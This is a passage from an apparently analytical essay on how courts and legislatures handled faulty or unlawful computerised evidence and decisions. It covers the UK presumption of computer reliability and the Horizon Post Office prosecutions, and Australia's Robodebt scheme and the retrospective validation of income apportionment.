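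The Commission agreed with them. It found that section 69 "serves no useful purpose", and said it knew of no difficulties in jurisdictions without an equivalent. It also recognised that repeal could harm defendants, who would have to produce some evidence of a fault, but it expected courts to apply this requirement leniently. It wrote that nobody would be convicted merely because the defence had failed to produce evidence of malfunction "which it was in no position to adduce".

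Paul Boateng, a Home Office minister, argued for the repeal in the House of Commons in June 1999, as Labour Hub's *What happens when Justice presumes computers are always reliable?* (2023) recounts. Parliament did not replace the section, so the old common-law presumption about mechanical instruments returned when the repeal took effect in 2000. The Commission had made clear that it counted computers as mechanical instruments, according to the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies' *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020). No statute included the Commission's assurance about defendants.

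### What the Commission's sources had argued

Christie compared the Commission's report with the works it cited and found that the Commission had misread or misrepresented them. The Commission relied on Colin Tapper, an Oxford law professor, for the first and third problems. It used his remark about the causes of computer error to justify a laxer rule in criminal cases, but the remark came from a passage criticising the law on computer evidence in civil cases for being too lax. Tapper argued elsewhere in the same article that a party using computer evidence should give its opponent the means to test it. The article the Commission relied on for the third problem was also about civil cases, and in it Tapper called the results in criminal cases, under section 69, "satisfactory".

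The warning in the second problem came from Stephen Castell, who had studied computer evidence for the government. He thought section 69 was hard to comply with, but he wanted new safeguards in its place so that organisations would build and run systems whose records a court could trust. The Commission's consultation paper also quoted *The Computer in Court*, a 1982 book by Alistair Kelman, a barrister, and Richard Sizer of the British Computer Society. They had proposed that whoever ran a computer system should swear to seven statements, on subjects including software testing, security and the logging of updates. An organisation could draft the first six before any dispute arose and add the last, about the particular printout, when it went to court. Kelman told Christie that the Commission never approached either of them.

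Christie shows convincingly that these experts did not support repeal without a replacement. His findings do less to undermine the Commission's criticisms of section 69 itself. Castell did consider certification increasingly impractical, and his remark may be accurate even if it was quoted out of context. Christie says he does not discuss in detail whether the recommendation was wrong. His evidence counts mainly against the decision to repeal the section without replacing it, because the Commission's own sources had offered alternatives.

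Ladkin, Littlewood and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Law Commission presumption concerning the dependability of computer evidence* that neither section 69's test of proper operation nor the presumption reflects how software behaves. Both treat a computer as either working properly or not at a given time. But almost any large program contains errors, which cause a failure only when particular circumstances coincide. Engineers therefore assess software's reliability by estimating how likely it is to fail over a given period.

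A computer system's good general record is weak evidence in cases that reach court because the system's output was unusual. Suppose a fault creates a false shortfall once in every 10,000 weekly balances. A single branch could expect to see it about once in 190 years, so a witness could honestly testify that the system worked. Yet across the roughly 17,000 sub-post offices that existed in 1999, the same fault would produce about 88 false shortfalls a year, and investigators would go to those branches because of them.

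### How the burden moves in a trial

The table compares the two rules for a prosecution in which accounting software shows that money is missing from a branch.

| Stage | Under section 69 | Under the presumption |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor offers the computer record | Must show that the computer was working properly | Need not prove anything about the computer |
| Defendant suspects a fault | Can challenge the prosecutor's evidence about the computer | Must find evidence that the software may have been faulty |
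| Defendant finds such evidence | Prosecutor must show that the fault did not affect the record | Prosecutor must prove that the software was working |
| Defendant finds none | Court decides whether the prosecutor has shown enough | Court takes the computer to have been working |

The presumption can be rebutted. The Ministry of Justice's *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that if a defendant shows that the software may not have been working correctly, the party relying on it must prove that it was. The prosecution must still prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but when the computer record is most of its case, a defendant who cannot cast doubt on that record has little left to argue.

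The best evidence of a fault is usually in error logs, lists of known bugs, audit reports and records of who has altered the data. The organisation that runs the system or its supplier holds these. In the Horizon cases, they were the Post Office and Fujitsu, which made the software. Prosecutors have a statutory duty to disclose relevant material, and a judge can exclude evidence that would make a trial unfair. Defendants can also ask for documents, but courts reject requests they consider "fishing expeditions", and a person who does not know that a log exists can hardly request it specifically. Elkington adds that even with a cooperative prosecutor, most defendants lack the knowledge to interpret such material and the money to hire someone who can. According to Christie, subpostmasters could not get enough legal aid to pay for experts.

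A typical defendant could therefore describe the symptoms of a fault, such as a balance that changed for no apparent reason, but not show its cause. American defendants face a similar obstacle when a company keeps secret how it calculates a risk score.

### The Horizon prosecutions

Subpostmasters are self-employed people who run post office branches, often inside a shop. They had to cover the shortfalls that Horizon recorded, and the Post Office prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Many pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a conviction for theft, so no jury in their cases considered whether Horizon was reliable.

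A group of subpostmasters eventually sued the Post Office, and in December 2019 the High Court examined Horizon's faults in detail in *Bates v Post Office (No 6: Horizon Issues)*. One fault, the "receipts and payments mismatch" bug, could arise when a user took certain legitimate steps to clear a discrepancy. The branch's screen then showed balanced accounts, while the central system recorded a shortfall that the subpostmaster had to pay. Christie points out that no user could have detected the bug. The litigation also revealed that people outside a branch could change its data without the subpostmaster knowing. The judge described the Post Office's attitude as "institutional obstinacy".

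The presumption could therefore be rebutted, but the evidence emerged only through a large civil case, twenty years after Horizon was introduced. In *R v Hamilton* (2021) the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, relying heavily on the evidence and findings from *Bates*. It quashed even the convictions of people who had pleaded guilty, because they had done so without knowing what the Post Office had failed to disclose.

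Hundreds of convictions remained, and separate appeals would have taken years. In May 2024 Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, which quashed all the convictions that met its conditions without requiring anyone to appeal. Australia's parliament had also used a single statute to deal with past decisions in bulk, but to validate them rather than reverse them. Past decisions are easier to undo when a legislature is willing to reverse every decision of a certain kind without examining each one.

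The 2024 Act left the presumption in place and did not settle every case. The Department for Work and Pensions had prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefit fraud, with the Post Office's support. In July 2026 critics were accusing the department of delaying reviews of those cases, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026). Other convictions involve Capture, an earlier Post Office program. Lord Beamish, who campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the first Capture case was going to the Court of Appeal and that the Post Office was opposing it, according to Parallel Parliament.

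### Whether disclosure mattered more than the presumption

The government has mostly blamed the Post Office's conduct for the wrongful convictions. Its press release *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) attributed them to "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence". It added that no change to the presumption could protect a defendant from a party that misleads the court.

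Elkington agrees that disclosure was the main problem, and doubts that section 69 would have saved the subpostmasters. After *Shephard* and *McKeown*, the Post Office would only have needed a witness to say that the Horizon terminals were working. The Capture cases may support this view somewhat. Branches used Capture in the 1990s, when section 69 was still in force, so any wrongful convictions from those years happened despite it. But there are fewer than 30 Capture cases, and courts had not yet decided whether the convictions were unsafe.

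Elkington proposes two reforms that would keep the presumption in place. The first is a new criminal offence of intentionally failing to make reasonable disclosure of digital evidence, which would deter prosecutors from hiding faults they know about. The second is a warning to juries, modelled on the one judges give about eyewitness identification, that digital evidence can be convincing and still be wrong. The warning could help only defendants who go to trial, so it would not have helped the many subpostmasters who pleaded guilty.

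The argument about disclosure is right about the Post Office's misconduct but separates it too sharply from the presumption. A prosecutor who must prove that a system works has to ask the supplier about its faults. The presumption removes that need, so any evidence of faults stays with the supplier unless the defendant knows enough to request it. This made the Post Office's silence more effective. A dishonest prosecutor could still have lied under section 69, but would have needed a witness to state in court that Horizon was working, and the defence could have questioned that witness. The government accepted in a press release that changing the presumption might leave defendants "better equipped to interrogate computer evidence against them".

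The problem extends beyond the Post Office. Managers at the Princess of Wales Hospital in Wales disciplined 70 nurses. Prosecutors charged some of them with wilful neglect, and some went to prison. Christie says unreliable computer evidence was central to the case.

### Attempts at reform

When the Ministry of Justice asked for proposals in 2020, Marshall and other lawyers and computer specialists recommended a two-stage procedure for cases where a party had reasonable grounds to challenge computer evidence. The party relying on the evidence would first disclose basic information, such as known bugs, security processes and relevant audits. If the disclosure revealed a problem, that party would have to prove that the problem had not affected the evidence. The proposal would have left most routine cases unchanged. Its supporters conceded that it might not have prevented the Post Office convictions.

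The government did not adopt it. In May 2022 James Cartlidge, a justice minister, told the House of Commons that the government had no plans to review the presumption, because it "has wide application and is rebuttable". *Hamilton*, decided a year earlier, had shown how hard the presumption could be to rebut.

A new government reopened the question in January 2025 with a call for evidence that ran until April. The Ministry of Justice asked whether the presumption was still fit for purpose and how easily a defendant could rebut it. It stressed that any reform had to be "practicable in the Criminal Justice System as it currently operates", and pointed out that section 69, if Parliament restored it unchanged, might now cover everything from a bank's accounting software to text messages.

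The ministry therefore proposed to limit reform to evidence that software generates. This would include the output of accounting programs such as Horizon and of software that detects fraud or plagiarism, as well as automated reports based on what hospital staff enter into handheld devices. It would exclude evidence that a device "merely captured or recorded", such as messages, photographs, breathalyser readings and reports of data extracted from a mobile phone. Excluding breathalysers would keep many driving cases out of any new procedure.

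Elkington considers this boundary unworkable. CCTV software can use an algorithm to fill in missing parts of an image, so a recorded image may be partly generated. A court would have to find out how each piece of evidence was produced before it could tell which rule applied. PROBabLE Futures (2025), an academic project on the use of AI in criminal justice, suggested three tiers of scrutiny instead. Regulated devices that follow fixed rules would face the least scrutiny, semi-automated technologies more, and complex systems that produce probabilities the most. The project also wanted to move the burden of proof to the prosecution and its expert witnesses. The tiers fit the technology better than a choice between captured and generated evidence, but courts would still have to decide which tier a product belonged to.

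The ministry had promised to publish a summary of the responses. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti was still asking in the House of Lords what had come of the exercise. She had moved an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have restored section 69 in full. *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing from the law reform charity JUSTICE, supported the amendment and warned that AI and deepfakes made it more urgent. According to Parallel Parliament, Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after the minister indicated there might be another way forward.

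Her second amendment, in March, was more flexible. It would have abolished the presumption but let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. A breathalyser reading that the driver accepted would have needed no extra proof.

Lord Arbuthnot supported the change with examples from a letter the minister had sent him. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. Parallel Parliament reports his observation that criminal justice in those countries had not "ground to a halt". The examples weaken the claim that a stricter rule must paralyse the courts, but they do not show how much the foreign rules protect defendants, since section 69 was also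 strict on paper.

Chakrabarti withdrew this amendment too, expecting ministers to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules. The bill became the Victims and Courts Act 2026 (UK Parliament, 2026) without either proposal.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, made up of judges, lawyers and others, writes those rules and discussed computer evidence at its next meeting. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) mention "potentially severe consequences" if prosecutors had to prove in every case that a computer was working correctly. The committee approved draft rules, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate.

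The draft was much narrower than the amendments. According to the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's agenda, it was meant to encourage compliance with existing statutory conditions. The relevant sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 cover business records and computer output that depends on information a person has supplied. For such output, the prosecution must prove that the information was accurate. The Act expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device has been properly set. Better compliance might therefore catch a clerk's typing error, but it would not expose a software fault like the one that created false shortfalls in Horizon.

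Even these changes were slow to arrive. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee made in June, left the part on hearsay evidence unchanged. The committee planned further meetings for July and October, but rules of procedure are poorly suited to removing a common-law presumption. When the committee discussed expert witnesses in June, it agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The reform attempts of 2025 and 2026 thus left the presumption in place, and ending it would take an Act of Parliament or a decision by a senior court.

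### How far the spread of computers drove the repeal

The case only partly fits the first condition for accommodation, because section 69 predates Horizon but not computers. British banks and insurers had been building large systems since the 1960s, and Parliament wrote the section with computers in mind. The networking of those systems came later and made it harder for any one witness to vouch for them.

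The strain on the rule was real but easy to exaggerate. The Commission said that compliance was becoming impractical, yet it had quoted Lord Griffiths's view that a witness familiar with the computer would nearly always be enough. If a store detective could satisfy section 69, the section was weak but hardly impossible to obey. Contested trials provide stronger evidence of strain, because arguments over section 69 could use up the Crown Court's time and money. The third condition is straightforward, since after the repeal anyone relying on a computer no longer had to show that it worked.

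Some of the Commission's reasons concerned problems that grew as computers spread: it became harder to certify complex systems and to vouch for somebody else's computer. Other reasons concerned faults in the section's design. It did not address data errors and it treated experts differently, which would have justified changing it even if computers had remained rare. These faults explain why Parliament removed section 69, but not why it did not replace the section. Castell suspects that the government wanted to save money, but he is hardly neutral, because it had passed over his recommendations. The submissions from the Post Office and the other large users are better evidence. They show that organisations with many computer records to put before courts wanted no replacement, and the Commission recommended none.

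The scale of computer use has been a clearer reason for keeping the presumption since the Horizon convictions began to collapse. Cartlidge defended the presumption in 2022 by pointing to its wide application, the minister in 2026 worried about the ubiquity of computers, and the rule committee feared the consequences of requiring proof in every case. By then nobody in government was claiming that the presumption described computers accurately. The concern about scale is a good argument against restoring section 69 word for word, because prosecutors would have to certify thousands of systems that no defendant doubts. It is a much weaker argument against Chakrabarti's March amendment, which would have required proof mainly when someone had reasonable grounds for a challenge.

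## Two unlawful ways of averaging income in Australian welfare

Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, averaged people's annual income to claim that they had been overpaid benefits. Recipients had to disprove a computer's figures, as did the subpostmasters whom Horizon's data incriminated. The government eventually conceded that the method was unlawful and refunded the money. Income apportionment, the much older practice of spreading the wages on a payslip over two or more benefit fortnights, was also unlawful and may have affected about seven times as many people, but Parliament validated it. Both practices broke the same basic rule in the same welfare system, so neither the rule nor the agency can explain why they ended so differently.

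### How Robodebt created false debts

Australia pays most working-age benefits by the fortnight and reduces them according to the person's income. Before December 2020 the agency generally had to count wages in the fortnight when the person earned them. Someone could therefore work for half the year and lawfully receive a full benefit for the other half. Robodebt relied on tax office records, which usually showed only what a person had earned over the whole year.

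*Lessons in lawfulness*, by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson (2023), describes how the agency handled a suspected debt. It asked the person for information to disprove the debt. If the person had none, the agency divided their income for the year by the number of fortnights and assumed they had earned that amount in each.

Suppose a benefit is worth A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of wages above A$100. (The real rules are more complicated.) A woman works for the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims nothing, then loses her job and claims the benefit for the other 13.

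| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Wages she earned, per fortnight | A$1,500 | A$0 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$500 |
| Wages after averaging | A$750 | A$750 |
| Benefit due according to the average | Not relevant | A$175 |
| Alleged overpayment, per fortnight | None | A$325 |

She owes nothing, but the averaged figures produce a debt of A$4,225. Averaging gives the right answer for a person whose wages barely change during the year. It gives the wrong answer for people who move in and out of work, who are especially likely to need benefits for part of a year.

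### The end of Robodebt

Deanna Amato challenged an alleged debt of this kind in the Federal Court, and the government agreed to orders in her favour before a trial. The orders, made in November 2019, declared the demand for payment invalid because averaged tax data could not satisfy a decision-maker that she owed the money. Courts in the United States and the Netherlands have also ruled against benefit software.

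The government repaid about A$751 million that it had wrongly collected from some 381,000 people. In November 2020 it also agreed to pay A$112 million to settle a class action. About 202,000 of the roughly 648,000 group members were ineligible for a share, according to the Parliamentary Library, because the agency had calculated their debts from payslips, bank statements or other information they had supplied. Many of those calculations probably used income apportionment.

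A royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt had been neither fair nor legal. Before the scheme began, officials had received advice that averaging would need new legislation. The class action's members challenged the earlier settlement because of the commission's evidence, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay them a further A$475 million. That month it also introduced the bill to validate income apportionment.

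### How apportionment moved wages between fortnights

Apportionment also spread income evenly, but over the period of a payslip, typically a week to a month. Anderson gives the example of a casual worker whose payslip shows A$1,400 for two weeks. The first week falls at the end of one benefit fortnight and the second at the start of the next. The worker earns A$1,120 in the first fortnight and A$280 in the second, but the payslip does not show this. An official who apportioned the wages would count A$700 in each fortnight.

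Apportionment can change the benefit even though total wages stay the same, because the reduction is not strictly proportional to income. Under the simplified rule above, the worker's true earnings would reduce the first fortnight's benefit to zero and leave A$410 in the second. With A$700 in each fortnight, the worker would get A$400 in total, so a review would produce a false debt of A$10. The error can also favour the recipient. If the worker had earned A$280 in the first fortnight and nothing in the second, the correct total would be A$910, but apportionment would give A$960.

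The Parliamentary Library worked through a case using the real rates of March 2020. A single person on JobSeeker Payment, the main unemployment benefit, had casual work and three payslips that overlapped with two benefit fortnights. Counting the wages as the person had reported them gave a total benefit of A$526.50. Apportioning them gave A$463.80, so a review would have claimed an overpayment of A$62.70, about 12% of the correct amount.

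Apportionment was a much more limited error than Robodebt's. It moved wages to a neighbouring fortnight, whereas Robodebt could move them by many months, into a period when the person had no work at all. The law also allowed officials to apportion wages when someone worked regular hours for regular pay. The practice became unlawful when they extended it to irregular work.

### How much of the work software did

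In Robodebt, the agency calculated and issued many debts with little or no human involvement, whereas apportionment was mainly manual. Under freedom of information law, Services Australia released its instructions for staff who examined old cases. These show that the original officials looked at a payslip or payroll report, found that it did not show daily earnings, and entered the wages as an even amount across the period.

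Officials used software to help with the arithmetic. The agency's records contain sheets from an "Earnings Apportionment Tool" and calculations from MultiCal, a separate program for working out past entitlements and debts that had a section called "Casual Earnings Apportionment". The agency had therefore built the unlawful method into its tools, but an official still had to decide to use it. The practice went back to at least 1991, so the software probably made an existing habit easier rather than creating it.

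The limited role of software made the practice harder to undo. The agency's computer system did not mark which debts officials had apportioned, so somebody had to check each record. For older debts, the evidence was often on paper. When Services Australia requested 893 paper files for a sampling exercise, the files took 12 weeks to arrive, and in 20 cases the archive had no records.

Under Robodebt, automation let the agency issue false debts quickly, but it also left better records for tracing them than apportionment did. The agency could identify debts that used averaged tax data. It also had an automatic process for removing income entries, which it had used in the Robodebt clean-up and considered using again for apportionment.

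### Six years from discovery to judgment

In October 2020, Rex Patrick, then a senator, questioned Services Australia about its use of payslips. In February 2021, a tribunal sent two debts back for recalculation. By then an amendment had taken effect that counted wages when an employer paid them and allowed the agency to spread them over more than one benefit fortnight. The amendment ended the apportionment problem for new wages, though parliament had not passed it for that purpose. Parliament had therefore accepted a similar kind of spreading before the public learned that the old kind was unlawful.

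The agencies stopped raising and reviewing affected debts in 2021 but kept collecting existing ones until October 2023. They did not offer to brief the Ombudsman until January 2023, although that office had been investigating complaints about the delays. In August 2023 Anderson published the finding that the agency had apportioned income unlawfully since at least 2003. Different lawyers had given the agencies conflicting advice on how to recalculate the debts, and officials planned to review old debts only if people asked.

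Anderson distinguished income apportionment from Robodebt, which the agencies had started and continued without legislation they knew they needed. Officials who apportioned income had misunderstood the Act. This makes the original error more forgivable, but it does not excuse three years of collecting debts after the agencies learned of the problem. *Accountability in Action* (Anderson, 2023), a second investigation published in December 2023, examined the agencies' response and found that they still had no strategy for compensating the people affected.

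### The choice between waiving, recalculating and validating

The Department of Social Services' *Resolution Approach to Income Apportionment* (2025) compared six options.

| Option | What it would have involved |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | About 160,000 debts and reviews would have stayed on hold indefinitely |
| Waive every debt that might be affected | The government would have given up A$4.4 billion, including about A$4 billion in refunds |
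| Recalculate every affected debt | Officials would have had to check 5.5 million debts and seek evidence from employers and banks |
| Validate apportionment | Existing debts would have stood, without compensation |
| Validate it and partly waive paused debts | People with cases on hold would have had up to A$200 taken off each debt |
| Validate it and set up a payment scheme | Existing debts would stand, but people could apply for a fixed payment |

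The government chose the last option, mainly because of the cost of recalculation, and the sampling exercise supports that reason. According to a progress report from January 2024, staff were taking an average of 1 hour and 12 minutes to investigate a debt and another 3 hours and 39 minutes to recalculate it. At that rate, investigating 5.5 million debts and recalculating the 63% that the sample suggested were affected would take about 19 million hours, or between five and six years for 2,000 full-time officials. That estimate excludes the time needed to contact employers, and the agency had few people with the necessary skills.

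Recalculation would also have introduced new mistakes. Services Australia checked 506 of the sample's recalculations and found that 194 were wrong, even though staff had received refresher training. Checkers corrected them, but a national programme would have needed the same checking on a far larger scale.

The department's second argument was that most errors were small. Officials recalculated 410 of the debts in the sample. According to the Parliamentary Library, 264 debts fell, 119 rose and 12 stayed the same. In the other 15 cases, the agency owed the person money. The median fall was A$99 and the median rise was A$67. In over 90% of cases, the person would still have owed something.

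These figures are useful but not very reliable. The sample covered only debts from 2003 onwards and left out family and child care payments. Only about 5% of the recalculations used evidence of the exact days people earned their wages. Most counted wages when the employer paid them, so they compared apportionment with another approximation. Errors were larger for people who had taken their cases to a tribunal, with a median fall of A$352 among the 28 whose debts went down. These people may have appealed because they had more to gain, but their results show that a small median can hide serious errors.

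A third argument against a full waiver was fairness to other debtors. It would have refunded people whose debts had nothing to do with apportionment, and people whose debts apportionment had reduced. In a submission to a Senate inquiry, Anderson replied that it might be fair to treat the two groups of cases differently, because an agency had broken the law in one and not in the other. His second report had suggested that a large-scale waiver could be the fairest option if individual reviews would take several more years.

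The department also argued that apportionment must have been reasonable because it had gone "largely unnoticed and unchallenged for decades". This is weak evidence, because to notice the error a person would have had to know both the daily earnings behind an old payslip and a rule that the agency itself had misunderstood.

Anglicare Australia, a network of charities, opposed validation because it denied people proper consideration of their cases and damaged confidence in the rule of law. The Greens had wanted the government to waive the paused debts. Their senator Penny Allman-Payne called the payment scheme a "win" for people on income support, but objected to the retrospective validation.

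The paused debts were the strongest case for a waiver. There were only about 148,000, so the difficulty of tracing millions of former recipients did not apply. But they were worth A$1.1 billion, and most would probably have remained after a recalculation, so waiving them all would have forgiven a lot of money that people owed. The Senate Community Affairs Legislation Committee recommended in October 2025 that the Senate pass the bill.

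### What the December 2025 Act did

The Act is an example of retrospective validation, in which a statute declares past decisions lawful although officials had no authority to make them. It covers wages earned between 1 July 1991 and 6 December 2020 and applies even if it affects rights that people had already acquired, with one exception described below.

The Act also turned the old practice into a formula. An official divides the wages by the number of days in the pay period, then multiplies the result by the number of those days that fall in the benefit fortnight. The Department of Social Services' *Validation of the historical use of income apportionment*, a guide for officials, gives the example of Duncan, a student whose payslip showed A$700 for 14 days. Twelve of the days fell in one benefit fortnight and two in the next, so an official counted A$600 in the first and A$100 in the second.

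Officials can now also lawfully use this formula for new decisions about old wages, including decisions about the 87,000 or so possible overpayments that the agency had put on hold. If they know in which fortnight someone earned the money, they must count it in that fortnight. If they know only the pay period, they apportion the money across that period. If they know neither, they count it when the person received it.

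The validation protects a debt only from the objection that an official apportioned the income, so a person can still argue that the agency got the wages themselves wrong. The Act also preserves claims under general law (legal rights that do not come from the social security statutes), which people can bring in the Federal Court as if parliament had never passed the Act. This exception is valuable in principle, but most of the debts are small and a lawsuit is expensive.

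Parliament also excluded Robodebt by listing its programs and their dates, but the scope of the exclusion is unclear. It covers income that officials treated "in accordance with" the Robodebt scheme, without mentioning tax data. A court could read this to exclude only averaged annual income, as the heading suggests, or every debt from those programs. The Parliamentary Library points out that officials working on Robodebt reviews calculated many debts from payslips, and probably apportioned the wages. A 2020 cabinet brief estimated that about 226,000 reviews had not used averaged tax data. Under the broader reading of the exclusion, some apportioned debts remain invalid.

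### The resolution scheme

People with an affected debt can apply for a one-off payment, whose size depends on the original debt. The minister announced these amounts:

- For a debt under A$200, the person gets the whole amount back.
- For a debt from A$200 to A$2,000, the payment is A$200.
- For a debt from A$2,000 to A$5,000, the payment is A$400.
- For a larger debt, the payment is A$600.

The payments do not depend on the size of the error, so the agency does not have to recalculate any debts. A person with the average potentially affected debt, A$810, would get A$200, about twice the median reduction in the sample. Many people will therefore receive more than apportionment cost them, including some whose debts it had reduced, while others will receive much less than it cost them. The largest reduction Services Australia had found by January 2024 was A$3,015, in a case that had gone to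 a tribunal.

Paying for each debt also has odd results. A person with five debts of A$300 each could receive A$1,000, while someone with one debt of A$15,000 would receive A$600.

People who accept a payment give up any further claim against the government over apportionment. The Parliamentary Library reports that Anglicare Australia thought people on low incomes would feel they had to accept even if they had lost more. The scheme covers debts only from 20 September 2003, when an amendment made the practice clearly unlawful for most payments, although the validation goes back 12 years further. Officials had accepted that apportionment was inconsistent with the Act from 1991, so the later date is hard to justify on legal grounds, though it does reduce the number of claims.

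Roughly 3 million people may have had an affected debt, and the department expected about 900,000 of them to apply. Applications are open for a year, and Anderson feared this would be too short to reach everyone. More than half of the debts belong to people who no longer receive any payment from the agency, so it may not know where they live. The government put the cost of the whole bill at A$286.4 million over its budget period, about 7% of what it would have refunded under a full waiver.

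The scheme does little for people with criminal convictions. The government contacted 159 people whose prosecutions were affected by apportionment, and two people convicted in such cases were in custody in November 2023. Prosecutors withdrew the cases still active. Anderson's submission objected that the bill did not appear to help anyone already convicted. Britain's parliament had quashed the Horizon convictions by statute a year earlier. A person who would have owed a debt anyway may still have a strong complaint, because prosecutors must prove the facts beyond reasonable doubt and may have relied on the wrong amount.

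### What the lawful method would have been

The lawful calculation remained in dispute until June 2026, when the High Court ruled in the case of Matthew Chaplin, a former grocery worker. He had received A$2,804 in youth allowance in 2014 and 2015 while working irregular shifts. He had reported his pay after tax instead of before, and the agency learned of this from the tax office in 2019. A tribunal put his debt at A$806.16.

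Chaplin's employer paid him each Thursday for the previous Monday to Sunday, but his benefit fortnights ended on a Wednesday. He received A$473.55, for example, for the week from 4 to 10 August 2014. One benefit fortnight ended on 6 August, and nobody could tell in which fortnight he had done the work. Chaplin argued that the agency could not count the money at all, because the Act required the agency to count income in the fortnight when he "first earned, derived or received" it. The department wanted to count it in the fortnight when he was paid.

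In *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026), all five High Court of Australia judges who heard the case agreed with the department. They read the Act as a set of instructions for an official, who has to work with the evidence available. An official who knows when a person received money, but cannot tell when they earned it, must count it when it was received. Under the Act, officials are to administer benefits promptly and cost-efficiently, which the judges treated as a reason not to require extensive inquiries. They also did not want people to gain from giving the agency incorrect information.

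Geoffrey Kennett, a judge in the court below, had dissented on this point. In his view, the Act allowed only one correct answer for each fortnight, whatever evidence an official had. If nobody could work out that answer, the official could not be satisfied that the person owed the disputed amount. This resembles the reasoning that ended Robodebt, but the agency had much better evidence in Chaplin's case. It knew that he had received the wages and roughly when he had earned them, whereas the annual tax data used in Robodebt could not show whether someone had earned anything during the relevant fortnights.

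The ruling required officials to put uncertain wages in one fortnight rather than spread them over two, so it did not approve apportionment. It also weakens one part of the government's case for validation, because pay dates are often easier to find than daily work records. But officials would still have had to open millions of files. Because the Act was already in force, the judgment changed little for most people. It may matter most to those who bring one of the preserved claims, since a court would then have to decide what the old law required.

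Michael Lye (2026), the department's secretary, welcomed the judgment and directed people with affected debts to the resolution scheme.

### Other practices that needed validation

The child care subsidy is a clearer example of a law being changed to fit software. In November 2025, parliament validated wrong start dates produced by the Department of Education's computer system. Those dates had given some families too much subsidy and others too little, and the Parliamentary Library could not establish how many people were affected. The validating statute did provide for compensation if the validation amounted to taking someone's property on unjust terms, which the constitution forbids.

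The child support bill of 2026 contains no such promise and no payment scheme. It would validate another old practice besides the rule on parents with less than 35% of a child's care. When new tax information led to a new assessment, the Act required the new assessment to apply from the start of the next month. For assessments made in the second half of a month, officials waited another month to give parents time to adjust. The Act gave the example of an assessment made on 20 October taking effect on 1 November, but under the agency's practice it would have started on 1 December. The bill would adopt the practice and delete the example.

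Officials had a sensible reason for the delay, but they could have openly asked parliament to allow it. Nobody has published an estimate of how many families it affected. In the other child support problem, the agency never built the 2018 change into its systems because it did not at first understand the change's effect, according to the government's explanatory memorandum. Applying the law to the 10,000 or so cases would have created an average debt of about A$560 each. Between 2019 and 2025 the agencies tried four times to prepare a correction, but none reached parliament.

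The opposition did not oppose the bill, and the voting record of the independent senator David Pocock shows that the Senate voted on it under a limit on debate. Whatever the bill's final form, people who thought the agency should have followed the old rules were unlikely to defeat it. One independent member of parliament called the bill technical and harmless, and criticised the government mainly for not reforming child support more broadly.

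The government responded differently when the employment department and Services Australia unlawfully cancelled some people's payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system for penalising job seekers who miss appointments or other requirements. The department commissioned one review of the law and another of the computer system. The government then changed its policies and practices without proposing to change the legislation, and penalties resumed in October 2026. The agencies could suspend the penalties while they corrected the process, whereas stopping apportionment had left almost the whole problem in place.

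### What the compliance register can show

Services Australia's register of its own legal breaches gives a rough idea of how often agencies ask parliament to change the law. By November 2025, the agency had marked 16 of the 144 issues on the register (11%) for legislation. The true share may differ if the register is incomplete or the classifications change.

Neither assumption is safe. The register began only in April 2025, and it missed at least one practice that the government wanted to validate, since the bill's change to child support start dates did not come from it. An issue that the agency marks for legislation also may not result in an accommodation, because parliament could clarify the law without approving what the agency had done.

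The percentage also gives every issue the same weight. Apportionment may have affected 3 million people, while the agency found a child support problem involving a third carer in only four cases over 21 months. Validation would look much more important if measured by people or money instead of by number of issues. The register also doesn't separate software errors from mistaken policies, so the 11% is not a rate for automated systems.

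One entry concerns urgent payments, which give people part of their next benefit early. About 440,000 people received one in 2024–25, although the agency had found the practice inconsistent with the payment rules. The 2026 bill would authorise such payments and set conditions for them. This is easier to defend than validating debts, because few people would want the agency to stop helping someone in an emergency while it waited for parliament. But the case shows that a useful service can become widespread before anyone checks its legal basis.

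### Proposals to regulate automated decisions

The Robodebt royal commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. Under the framework, people would have a clear way to seek review, agencies would explain in plain language when they used automation, and independent experts could examine the rules built into the software. The government began consulting on a framework in November 2024, and in 2026 it was still developing proposals to regulate automated decisions across its agencies.

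Expert access would have helped in the child care subsidy case, where comparing the programmed start dates with the statute could have revealed the error. It would have done less to stop Robodebt, because officials already knew the method had a legal problem. A duty to publish the legal authority for a system before using it would be more valuable for that kind of failure.

If the new rules cover only decisions that software makes without a person, they will miss apportionment, in which officials chose an unlawful method and a program, MultiCal, did the sums. A broader definition would include MultiCal, but also a great many ordinary calculators and forms. Under either definition, a duty to record how officials reached each figure would help, because apportioned debts were so expensive to find without such records.

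The agency's compliance program found that social security law may not permit it to automate decisions on advance payments, which people repay out of later benefits. The 2026 child support bill does not deal with this. The government could settle the matter with new rules that either require an official to make these decisions or authorise the computer to keep making them.

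## Benefit software that courts ruled against in the United States and the Netherlands

The Australian government conceded the case against Robodebt before trial. Governments in Arkansas, Idaho, Michigan and the Netherlands defended their benefit software in court and lost, so judges had to explain what was wrong with it. The judges' reasons largely determined what each government could lawfully do next.

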